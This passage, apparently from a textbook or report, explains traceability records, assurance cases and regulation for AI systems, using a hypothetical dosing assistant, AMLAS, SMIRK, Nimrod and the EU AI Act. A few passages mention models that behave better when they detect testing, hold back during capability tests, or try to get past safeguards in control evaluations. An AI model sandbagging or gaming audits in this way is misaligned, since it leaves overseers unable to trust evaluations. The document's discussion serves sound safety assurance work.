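A correct link can still lead to a result for the wrong version. To prevent this, a program can calculate a file's *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that identifies its contents. Changing one comma in the assistant's instructions changes the hash completely, and finding a different file with the same hash is impractical. A version number doesn't provide this protection because an engineer can edit the file and forget to change the number.

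Azarang, whose survey found that no delivery platform records a full fingerprint of an AI system by default, sets four conditions for a justified release:

- The software package is the one the testers evaluated.
- The model, instructions, tools and settings are also the same.
- The evidence came from that combination and not from an earlier one.
- The approval covers that combination, comes from someone entitled to give it, and has the right place in time relative to the evidence.

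Some items, such as the address of the hospital's database, have to differ between the laboratory and the wards. If the team took one fingerprint of everything, every release would look like a mismatch, and people would soon ignore the warnings. The team therefore has to declare in advance which items must match.

Azarang describes a real company pipeline that had a full set of tests and a gate to block bad releases, but the field for the system's identity was empty in all 14 evidence records. The only remaining identifier was the name of a server slot, which was the same for two different releases. None of the pipeline's checks detected the problem.

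A hash can show that a file hasn't changed, but not that its contents are true. If a tester invents a result and then hashes the file, the hash will match for as long as the file stays the same. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) attributes one type of fabrication to the record being "the only witness to the event it described". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly notes that certified logs of AI agents can still contain a wrong link.

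### Why outsiders can't confirm which model they are using

The dosing company can fingerprint its own instructions and code, but the language model runs on another company's computers, so the dosing company can record only the name of the model it requested. Azarang cites a study of nine model providers and seven hosting companies, none of which published information that would let an outsider verify that the model being served was the documented one.

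Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has proposed a remedy. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, warns that the "Model 4.5" people use today and the one they use tomorrow might be different models, and suggests three steps:

1. The provider publishes a hash with each version of the model it deploys, and can run the model in a mode where the same input always gives the same output.
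2. The provider runs its published safety tests inside a sealed part of a processor, which produces complete transcripts and a certificate of what ran there.
3. The provider deposits a copy of the model with a third party, who releases it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are more dangerous on every tracked risk. Anyone can then check the hash and repeat the tests.

The third step, the release, matters most because until then a provider could publish the hash of one model and serve another, and outsiders couldn't calculate the hash themselves. Tang suggests using zero-knowledge proofs before the release, a mathematical technique that could show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. The model's hash also doesn't cover the instructions and tools around it, which the dosing company would have to fingerprint separately.

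Hashes can also help when a model can detect that it is being tested. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes that an auditor choose at random, before the system goes live, which of its future requests to check. The auditor publishes a hash of the list without revealing its contents, then releases the list afterwards. The system can't behave better on the audited requests because it can't detect which they are, and the auditor can't swap awkward cases for easier ones. The method has so far worked only in simulations. It also requires somebody to judge real answers afterwards, which in a hospital means access to patients' records.

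### What a change invalidates

deVadoss would attach an expiry date and a fingerprint to every claim about a system. When the date passes or the fingerprint no longer matches, the claim lapses and a fallback takes over. A blanket rule like this is safe, but for the dosing assistant it would mean repeating months of work after each small edit. Trace links let the team be more selective:

| Change | What no longer holds | What the team repeats |
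|---|---|---|
| New version of the language model | Every result that depends on its answers, including the measured effect of the filter and of the pharmacists | All tests of answers, and the study with planted errors |
| Reworded instructions | Every result that depends on the model's answers | All automated tests, and the pharmacist study if the assistant now makes different kinds of mistake |
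| New tool, such as access to blood results | The list of hazards as well as the results | The hazard analysis, then the tests for old and new hazards |
| New guideline publisher | The claim that the library holds no outdated guidelines | The test with planted guidelines, using that publisher's documents |
| Kidney limit lowered from 60 to 45 | The operating boundary | Tests on patients between the two limits |
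| New version of the automated grader | Comparisons with earlier scores | Grading of stored answers and planted errors |

If the old model made crude mistakes and the new one makes plausible ones, the pharmacists' catch rate of 60% could fall sharply. It is easy to forget to remeasure this rate because the pharmacists haven't changed.

The team should mark the affected links as out of date but keep them, because the old results still hold for version 2.3. An investigator may need them if a patient was harmed while that version was in use.

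Testing ten versions makes at least one mistaken approval much more likely than testing one. deVadoss considers halving the permitted chance of error each time, to 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second and so on, which keeps the total below 5%. But later versions then need many more tests. To show a failure rate below 1%, the first version would need 368 tests without a failure and the tenth would need 988. An alternative is to restore part of the permitted chance of error whenever a version passes. This limits the proportion of approved versions that are bad, rather than the chance of approving any bad version.

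Some changes happen without the team's knowledge, for instance when a provider updates a model without changing its name. The team can ask the assistant the same 50 questions every night and investigate if the answers shift. This takes minutes, though it won't catch every change.

### How incidents add to the record

An incident can show that a mitigation is weaker than the team thought, or that a hazard was missing from the list. Suppose a doctor dictates a question into a phone, the phone transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", and the assistant confirms that the larger dose is safe for that patient. Every link in the record may be correct, but the record doesn't cover this hazard because nobody had considered dictation.

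The team adds misheard numbers to its list of hazards and writes a requirement that the assistant must repeat any dictated dose and wait for the doctor to confirm it. The testers turn the incident into a permanent test, with variations such as "thirteen" and "thirty". If the hazard was already on the list, the team instead has to find out which mitigation failed and raise its estimate of the risk. It should also check every other risk that relies on the same mitigation.

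All of this depends on logs from the time of the incident. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging from May 2026, requires logs that let an authority verify that the system was running as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider has to keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. For the dosing assistant, that could mean years, because some drugs damage the kidneys slowly.

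### Changes that regulators accept in advance

Regulators traditionally approve a fixed version of a product, which works poorly for an AI system that changes every few weeks. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

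The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for each one, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect each other.

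If the FDA regulated the dosing assistant as a device, the plan might allow the company to retrain the assistant's filter twice a year, as long as the new filter stops at least 95% of harmful answers in a fresh test and the assistant refuses no more than 3% of routine questions. If the new filter failed, the company would keep the old one. Extending the assistant to children would change who it is for and would normally need a new application.

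Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a *substantial modification* is legally a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, the check it must pass before sale (*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, 2026). CEN's draft, adapting the Act's definition, describes a substantial modification as a change after the system has gone on the market that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act's recitals give a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, and exempt changes that the provider determined in advance and that formed part of the original assessment.

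A change to the CV-ranking software could be planned or substantial. Suppose the provider's original assessment covered retraining every three months on recent applications, with the same method and the same 80% limit for the shortlisting ratio. A retrained model that meets the limit is a planned change. If the provider then lets the software reject applicants without a recruiter, the provider needs a new assessment, however accurate the software is. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists the move from decision support to automated decisions among the changes of purpose that count as substantial.

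*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the European Commission has not settled whether gradual drift in a system's behaviour counts as "foreseen" when the provider predicted its limits but not its direction. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that it is also unsettled how much a system must change for the modification to count as substantial. These questions matter to customers as well as providers, because a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties.

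That gives companies a reason to choose changes that look small. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a hospital or an employer might adapt a system through its written instructions instead of retraining the model, and then argue that it hasn't substantially modified the system, even if the effect is the same. A traceability record makes that argument harder to sustain. If the new instructions cause the system to fail tests it used to pass, they have changed its behaviour, even without retraining.

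A plan can also permit too much. For example, "We may retrain the model to improve performance" allows almost any change. A subtler mistake is to compare each version only with the previous one. If the plan allows accuracy to drop by one percentage point per update, ten updates can lower it from 95% to 85% even though each one passes. The plan should therefore require each new version to meet the limits in the original assessment.

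## Building an assurance case from the traced evidence

A traceability matrix can show that the dosing assistant passed its test for outdated guidelines, but not why passing that test makes the risk to patients acceptable. An assurance case sets out that reasoning so that other people can check it.

Bloomfield and colleagues build assurance cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement about the system that could be true or false. *Evidence* consists of facts, such as test results. An *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. An *assumption* is a claim that the case treats as true without justifying it.

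### From a passed test to an acceptable risk

The dosing company accepts a risk only if it would seriously injure no more than one patient in ten years. In the larger test, the assistant answered 3,000 ward questions without quoting an old dose, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. If the wards ask 12,000 such questions a year, the result is consistent with up to 12 old doses a year, or 120 in ten years. To stay within the company's limit, no more than one in 120 of those doses can seriously injure someone. The matrix has no entry for that injury rate because it concerns patients, not software.

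This part of the case could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Outdated doses will seriously injure no more than one patient in ten years |
| Argument | Injuries per year are the number of old doses multiplied by the share of them that injure someone |
| Claim about the software | The assistant quotes no more than 12 old doses a year |
| Evidence | No old doses in 3,000 ward questions; 12,000 such questions a year |
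| Claim about patients | No more than one old dose in 120 causes a serious injury |
| Evidence | Pharmacists' review of 400 past changes to recommended doses |
| Assumptions | The test questions, from March, are typical of the year; the publishers' lists are correct |

Suppose the pharmacists find four changes among the 400 where the old dose would have seriously injured a typical patient. That is one in 100, so the main claim fails even though the assistant has passed every test. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be as high as one in 44, and the team would need more than 8,000 tests without a failure to offset that. It may be easier to have a pharmacist confirm every dose of the few drugs involved, and to add a claim about how reliably pharmacists do so.

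Each step also needs a *side claim*, which explains why the lower claims are enough to establish the higher one. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their outlines to save space, but say that a real case has to spell them out. Here the side claim would be that old doses reach patients only through the assistant's answers on screen. The printouts beside the drug cabinet make this false, so the team has to add a claim about printouts or narrow the main one.

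The main claim of an assurance case should be about harm. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for assuming a system is safe if it does what they intended, since a system can meet its specification and still hurt people.

Two teams could write the same case so differently that an assessor would struggle to compare the two versions. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, consider assurance cases suitable for AI because engineers often can't explain a model's behaviour well enough to prove it safe and have to argue from tests and statistics. But they say assessors need a common template and vocabulary before they can challenge a case's logic.

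### AMLAS, stage by stage

The best-known assurance case template for machine learning is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It divides the work into six stages that run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a standard argument pattern, and the completed patterns together form the safety case for the learned component.

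| Stage | What the team does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the system's safety requirements depend on the learned component | Safety requirements for the component, in everyday terms |
| 2. Requirements | Translates them into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, and checks these through expert review or simulation | Requirements that the data and the model have to serve |
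| 3. Data | Specifies what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collects and checks it | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification, with a log of decisions |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one with the help of the internal tests | The model and a record of why the team chose it |
| 5. Verification | Has independent testers try the model on data its developers have never seen | A result for every requirement |
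| 6. Deployment | Builds the model into the whole system and tests it in realistic scenarios | Test results and a log of known errors, which complete the case |

For a self-driving car, the scoping stage might produce a requirement that the component must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away and "in their correct position". An engineer can't test that until the team defines "correct" in the next stage, for example as within five pixels of the true position in the image. In the data stage, the team then has to make sure that people labelled the pedestrians' positions at least that accurately. If the finished model fails in bright sunlight, the team may have to go back and collect more sunlit images.

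Checks at the data stage can reveal problems that a good accuracy score would hide. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure that had excellent reported accuracy, although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. A requirement for balance between the sexes would have exposed this before anyone trained the model. Completeness is harder. For a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign, covering seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction gives 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most real datasets will have gaps, and ask the team to identify them and explain why they don't matter.

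AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given, so it inherits any gap in the original hazard analysis. It also assumes that the team controls training. The dosing company could follow the stages for scoping, requirements, verification and deployment, but not the stages for data and training, because another company chose the data and trained the language model.

### SMIRK, a complete public case

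In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe was the first complete AMLAS case by people who hadn't helped devise the method. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When its radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then rejects images that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.

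The team identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for no reason, which they call ghost braking. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do almost nothing if the car suddenly brakes by itself.

SMIRK's operational design domain was kept as small as possible. It covers a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even for this domain, the assurance case needed 34 separate items of documentation, data and results.

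Engineers from a company that had not developed the model ran the verification tests. These are the results for the four requirements about detection:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
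| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections, which can cause ghost braking. In the tests, the cage reduced them from 330 to 23, but it also rejected real people. Missed pedestrians within 80 metres, the more severe hazard, rose from 210 to 2,972.

The last row contains a discrepancy. The requirement is that at least 99% of sequences be free of repeated misses, but the limit in the results table is failures in 3%. SMIRK's 2.3% failure rate is within that limit but above the 1% that the requirement permits. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements and don't explain the difference.

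In their detailed results, all 2,762 extra misses caused by the cage's rejections were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them (92%) involved the same figure, a construction worker. The team had trained SMIRK on only three of the simulator's eight human figures, none dressed for a building site, so the cage probably rejected the worker because of his unfamiliar clothes. These misses matter more than those of children, whom Borg and colleagues single out as the hardest group. Most of the children that SMIRK missed were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range of the requirements, whereas the worker was close and SMIRK never reconsiders an object that the cage has rejected. After one mistaken rejection, avoiding him would be up to the driver, and the tests did not include a driver.

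The verification set is also weaker than its size suggests. Many of its 208,884 images are nearly identical because they show three figures and two simple shapes, filmed at ten frames per second.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK began braking in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and in none of the 13 with another object. Two of the 25 ended in collisions, but they count as passes because the test was whether SMIRK started to brake. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at 15.99 metres per second after starting at 16. The car had about a second before impact, long enough for hard braking to slow it considerably, and Borg and colleagues don't explain why it barely slowed. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the operating domain, SMIRK's rate of failing to brake could still be as high as 11%.

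Borg and colleagues are open about other limits:

- SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and they warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.
- Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, and the only other objects are five basic shapes.
- The cage is so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for anything within ten metres.
- With the cage on, SMIRK missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture.

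They also found that the project's industrial partners were so worried about liability that they removed most of the record of who contributed what. A real manufacturer would need that record to find out who approved the 3%.

SMIRK is still a reasonable example despite these weaknesses. Outsiders can find them because the team published the code, the data and the whole argument, which commercial developers almost never do.

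Standards and methods now cover some of what the team had to improvise. ISO published ISO 21448, its standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, in 2022 and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in 2024. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error, using a simulated delivery vehicle. The data and learning stages overlap in this case because the rewards influence which situations the vehicle explores and therefore what data it learns from.

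### Hospital software and driverless lorries

Safety cases are already routine for health software in England. Manufacturers must follow DCB0129, a clinical risk management standard that requires a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. The log records each hazard with its causes, controls and remaining risk. The report sets out the argument, based on the log, that the product is safe enough to release. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work. A companion standard, DCB0160, sets similar requirements for the organisation that uses the software. NHS England's 2025 guidance applies both standards to AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes.

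Dividing the work between manufacturer and hospital makes sense for a product like the dosing assistant, because the company can show that its filter blocks dangerous answers, but only the hospital can show that a pharmacist answers the phone at night. But DCB0129 covers all kinds of health software and doesn't specify how many tests a language model needs or how to choose them, so a clinical safety officer still has to judge whether 3,000 questions are enough.

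In May 2025, the American company Aurora announced that it had "closed" its safety case for driverless lorries between Dallas and Houston. Its published framework starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. It supports this with claims about normal driving, faults, continuous improvement, foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and the company's trustworthiness. The last claim is unusual but reasonable, because everyone outside Aurora depends on the company for the evidence. They can examine how the claims fit together, but they can't see most of the test results behind them.

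"Closed" is also a poor word, because later events can give a company reason to reopen a claim. Waymo published its approach to safety cases in 2023, and its cars have since driven onto a flooded road and into freeway construction zones. Each incident gave the company a reason to reopen a claim about where its cars can drive safely. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers update the case whenever they retrain a model, change its data or find that its operating conditions have changed.

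### Arguing that a general-purpose model is safe

Developers of the most capable AI models have borrowed the idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that AISI made them a research topic in 2024. AISI's researchers have published sketches and templates. One is for an *inability* argument, that a model can't do something dangerous, such as help with a serious cyberattack. Another is for a *control* argument, that the safeguards around a model would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one.

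To make an inability argument, a developer typically starts with a harm and works out which tasks someone would need the model's help with to cause it. Testers then try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model fails, the developer argues that it couldn't contribute much to the harm.

The weakest step in the assurance case is the inference from "the model failed the test" to "the model can't do the task". The testers may have used poor prompts or given the model too few tools. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and that some abilities become apparent only after prompting, fine-tuning or realistic use. A model might also hold back if it recognises that it is being tested.

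The same problem affects control arguments in another form. Their evidence usually comes from experiments in which a team tries to make a model get past the safeguards, so the result depends on how well the team imitates a model that is actually trying to get past them. If the team misses attacks that such a model would find, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

Some steps in assurance cases have no argument. Feakins and colleagues found a template in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence is enough.

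Developers can instead argue that a model adds little to the risk people can already create with search engines or older models. Lee and colleagues warn that many baseline systems were never formally certified. If the baseline was unsafe, showing that a new model is no worse doesn't show that it is safe.

Feakins and colleagues' broadest objection is that these arguments focus on release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not because the test planes didn't crash. A safety case for a language model should therefore also cover earlier choices, such as whether to remove information about chemical and biological weapons from the training data.

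I accept the criticism but not the whole comparison. Engineers know why a thicker wing is stronger, whereas AI developers can rarely say how a training decision will change what a model does. Developers should record these decisions, but for now the argument has to rely more on tests than it would for an aircraft. Feakins and colleagues also have a stake in the matter, since all three work at the University of York and Habli helped to write AMLAS.

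The same weaknesses affect companies that build on these models, because they can't repair the provider's part of the argument on their own. The survey by Mirto and colleagues found that research on satisfying regulators of AI agents also relies mainly on assurance cases and analysis of the rules, so a poor argument may affect many products besides the model itself.

### Recording the reasons for doubt

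A reader who spots a weak step should be able to record it in the case. Assurance specialists call a reason why a claim might not hold a *defeater*. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish between two kinds:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. A doctor reports that the assistant quoted an old dose last Tuesday.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim. Someone discovers that the test copy was connected to the live guideline library. The claim may still be true, but the test no longer supports it.

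The team responds to each defeater with new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim. If it can do none of these, it leaves the defeater open and visible to the person approving the release. To find defeaters, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for missing hazards, poor test coverage and personal bias, or trying to prove the claim false in a written *counter-case*.

For the dosing assistant, a counter-case might start from the claim that outdated doses will injure several patients in the first year. Its author would look for publishers who announce changes late, doctors who trust old printouts, and drugs for which a small change in dose is dangerous. This search differs from the original team's and may turn up different facts.

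The claims about software and about patients each depend on a 95% limit. As with the ten hospital departments, the more such limits a case combines, the more likely it is that at least one is too low, which makes it hard to reduce all these doubts to one number.

The assumptions are harder to quantify. No test provides a probability that the publishers' lists are correct, so somebody has to guess, and the final figure will look as precise as the ones that came from tests. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the "calculus of confidence" as very much a research topic. They say that in many situations teams will have to work on the defeaters until they judge that none is still a significant source of doubt. In 2017, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed the proposed methods of calculating confidence and found that they could produce implausible results. A team can still calculate confidence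 in the parts that rest on test data, as long as it doesn't combine those figures with guesses.

### A case for a conclusion already chosen

The most serious criticism of assurance cases is that they encourage confirmation bias in the people who write them. Nancy Leveson, whose accident model underlies STPA, argued in 2011 that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and stop once they find it. She argued that safety analysis should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

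The standard example of a flawed safety case involves Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the work was full of errors and undermined by a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. Those involved had therefore treated the safety case as paperwork.

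BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" when it handed the work over. A search of a traceability record for unresolved hazards would have revealed this. But the Ministry of Defence's team accepted the case, and so did QinetiQ, the independent adviser, which had not properly checked it.

Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", and some AI researchers fear it will happen again. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. A safety case should work that way, but the Nimrod case was meant to as well.

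Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", to turn attention from proving safety to finding risks. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. An influential paper on AI safety cases has since suggested reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case, which Feakins and colleagues dislike because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. Who writes the risk case seems more important than this history. A team that writes both documents will probably have the same blind spots in the second. A risk case written by a separate team that gains nothing from the release does much the same job as a counter-case.

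### Whether independent challenge works

The usual replies to Leveson are to have independent reviewers challenge the case and to record their doubts. Bisconti and Galisai want adversarial testers to be organisationally separate from the developers. Lee and colleagues propose a "validator" that government bodies or accredited third parties could use to check whether a case is complete and its evidence is authentic.

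There is little evidence that these measures work. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops in which officials and outside experts from the United States and Germany looked for defeaters in their templates. They used the feedback to revise the templates, but the workshops had no comparison group, and nobody can tell how many weaknesses the experts missed.

This section's examples of independent review are not encouraging either. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser. SMIRK had independent testers, two formal inspections by reviewers from the partner organisations, and academic peer review, but the mismatch between 1% and 3% still reached publication. These examples suggest that the label "independently reviewed" is weak evidence without a record of what the reviewers checked and found. They don't prove that review is useless, because we don't know how many errors the reviewers removed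 before anyone else saw the case.

A company can test its reviewers the way it tests its pharmacists, by planting errors. The dosing team could plant ten faults in a copy of its case, such as a result from the wrong version, a quietly loosened threshold and an assumption that the ward logs contradict. If the reviewers find only four, their approval of the real case is weak evidence that it is sound.

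## What regulators require and how they use the evidence

Regulators limit the dosing company's freedom to decide who reviews its assurance case and how much they see. For many AI systems, the law now determines what the evidence must contain, who reads it before the product goes on sale, and what that reader can demand.

### The AI Act's chain for high-risk systems

The CV-ranking software makes a good example because the EU AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Four provisions determine what evidence its provider needs:

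| Provision | What it requires | What the CV software's provider could show |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Identify the risks, reduce them and test the system | The chain from career gaps to a lost job, the 80% limit and the result for each position |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | Describe the system and the evidence before sale, and keep the description up to date | Test reports, data descriptions and a history of changes |
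| Article 17, quality management | Have procedures that produce this evidence for every version | Rules on who may change the 80% limit and how often to repeat the tests |
| Article 43, conformity assessment | Check before sale that the system and the procedures comply | A record of the check and a signed declaration |

Article 9 of the European Commission's text requires providers to test a system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before it goes on the market. Because the thresholds must be set in advance, a provider can't lower one to 75% after the system scores 76%. A reviewer can enforce this only if the record shows when the provider set the threshold. Probabilistic thresholds allow for some failures, but Article 9 doesn't specify a confidence level or a minimum number of tests, so a provider could support the same claim with ten clean results or 3,000.

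Under Article 9, testing should also help the provider identify the best risk management measures. A company that tests only the finished product will find out whether it passes, but too late to choose between mitigations.

Annex IV requires test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, along with the metrics, the main characteristics of the test data and a description of the risk management system. It doesn't expressly require a link from each risk to its tests, so a provider could hand over a list of 40 risks and a folder of 200 test reports and leave the reader to match them up. That would be hard to reconcile with Article 11, which requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance in a "clear and comprehensive form". A traceability matrix is an obvious way to link risks to tests, but the provider may choose another.

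*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets small and medium-sized companies provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. The form reduces paperwork but not testing, because their systems must still meet the same requirements as those of larger companies.

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires a quality management system that covers 13 topics, including test procedures, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff. This system is meant to ensure that later versions are also well documented, even if the engineer who documented the current one leaves. The provider must also keep the documentation for ten years after the AI system goes on the market.

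Many providers can't complete the file alone because they build on another company's model. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the model's supplier will give. Breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. These rules give the dosing company a legal reason to ask what its supplier knows about the model's weaknesses. But the Act ties the agreement to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a small company may still have to negotiate what that includes.

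### Who checks the system before sale

In most cases, providers check their own high-risk software before selling it. The alternative is a check by a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

| System | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, education and most other uses the Act lists | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
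| Medical devices and other products under EU laws that work together with the Act | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
| Cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever their own laws require; most of the AI Act doesn't apply to them directly |

The provider of the CV software therefore checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and whether its development work matched that documentation. It then signs a declaration that the system complies. If the company has pooled the shortlisting rates for different positions, people outside it may not notice until a rejected applicant complains.

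The dosing assistant would probably face a stricter check. If it counts as a medical device in a risk class that needs outside assessment, the notified body for the device must also check it against the AI requirements. The July amendment added an assessment of the AI quality management system to that procedure. The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the Act applies directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

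The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the amendment, the reasons were late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities.

Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could launch its CV software in November 2027 and go on selling the same design without a technical file. The exemption is less useful for software that changes every few weeks, because after a significant change all the duties apply at once, and the company would have to reconstruct evidence it had never collected. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

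### What a harmonised standard gives a provider

The Act's requirements are broad, and standards are supposed to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write these standards at the European Commission's request. The first was EN 18286. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers how an AI provider in any sector defines, implements and maintains its quality management system.

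A published standard gains special legal effect only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and the legal effect began on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

A provider that follows a cited standard gains a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have reason to conclude otherwise. A provider may use another method, but then has to show that it is good enough.

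The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which concerns the provider's organisation, so following it creates no presumption that a system's risks are acceptable or its tests adequate. The dosing company could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still have an assistant that gives a wrong dose to one in 40 patients with reduced kidney function. For the same reason, following EN 18286 doesn't let the provider of a biometric system avoid a notified body. To do that, the provider would need to apply standards or common specifications for the requirements on the system itself.

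The standard closest to the subject of traceability is EN 18228, on risk management, which was still a draft in late 2026. The German public consultation on CEN-CENELEC's text closed on 11 November. The draft borrows many terms from medical device safety, and four of its parts bear directly on the record:

- **Risk management file.** The draft takes its definition from ISO 14971 and adds that the test plan belongs in the file, so a reviewer can compare the tests the company planned with those it ran.
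- **Testing.** Separate clauses cover the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, and monitoring and reporting. A note says that the final report "may contain statistical analysis". A definition with "may" in it would allow a report of 200 clean tests with no upper limit on the failure rate.
- **Verification of controls.** CEN-CENELEC accepts tests, inspections or a review of documents as objective evidence that a system meets its requirements. For the dosing assistant's filter, a review of documents could confirm only that it is switched on.
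- **Completeness.** The draft has a clause on the "completeness of risk control". The clause of the same name in ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to check that they have dealt with the risks from every hazardous situation they identified.

The draft lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow even a final, cited version and accept very different risks.

The influence of these standards has led to a dispute about who writes them. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate and that the public can't find out who sits on the committee, whose interests they represent or what its minutes say. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. According to the decision, the Commission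 reviews the substance of a standard before approving it and is working to involve civil society. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations for more transparency and suggested ways to do so.

That is a request, not an order. It still matters to anyone who reads a provider's evidence, because a word such as "may" in a definition can determine whether the evidence includes a confidence limit. Outsiders usually have to pay to check the wording. For example, the German edition of the draft on risk management costs at least €173.40.

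### What American device reviewers expect to see

The FDA reviews evidence for many medical devices before they go on sale. Its 2023 guidance, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, sets out what manufacturers should send. It recommends "enhanced" documentation if a fault could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury before any mitigations are taken into account. This recommendation would apply to the dosing assistant if the FDA regulated it as a device.

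The submission should include the risk management file, the software requirements, the design, the version history and the test results. The test reports should give the expected result, the observed result and the verdict. An older version of the guidance called for a separate traceability analysis. Under the 2023 version, manufacturers should instead build the links into the other documents, so that a reviewer can trace a risk to a requirement and then to its test.

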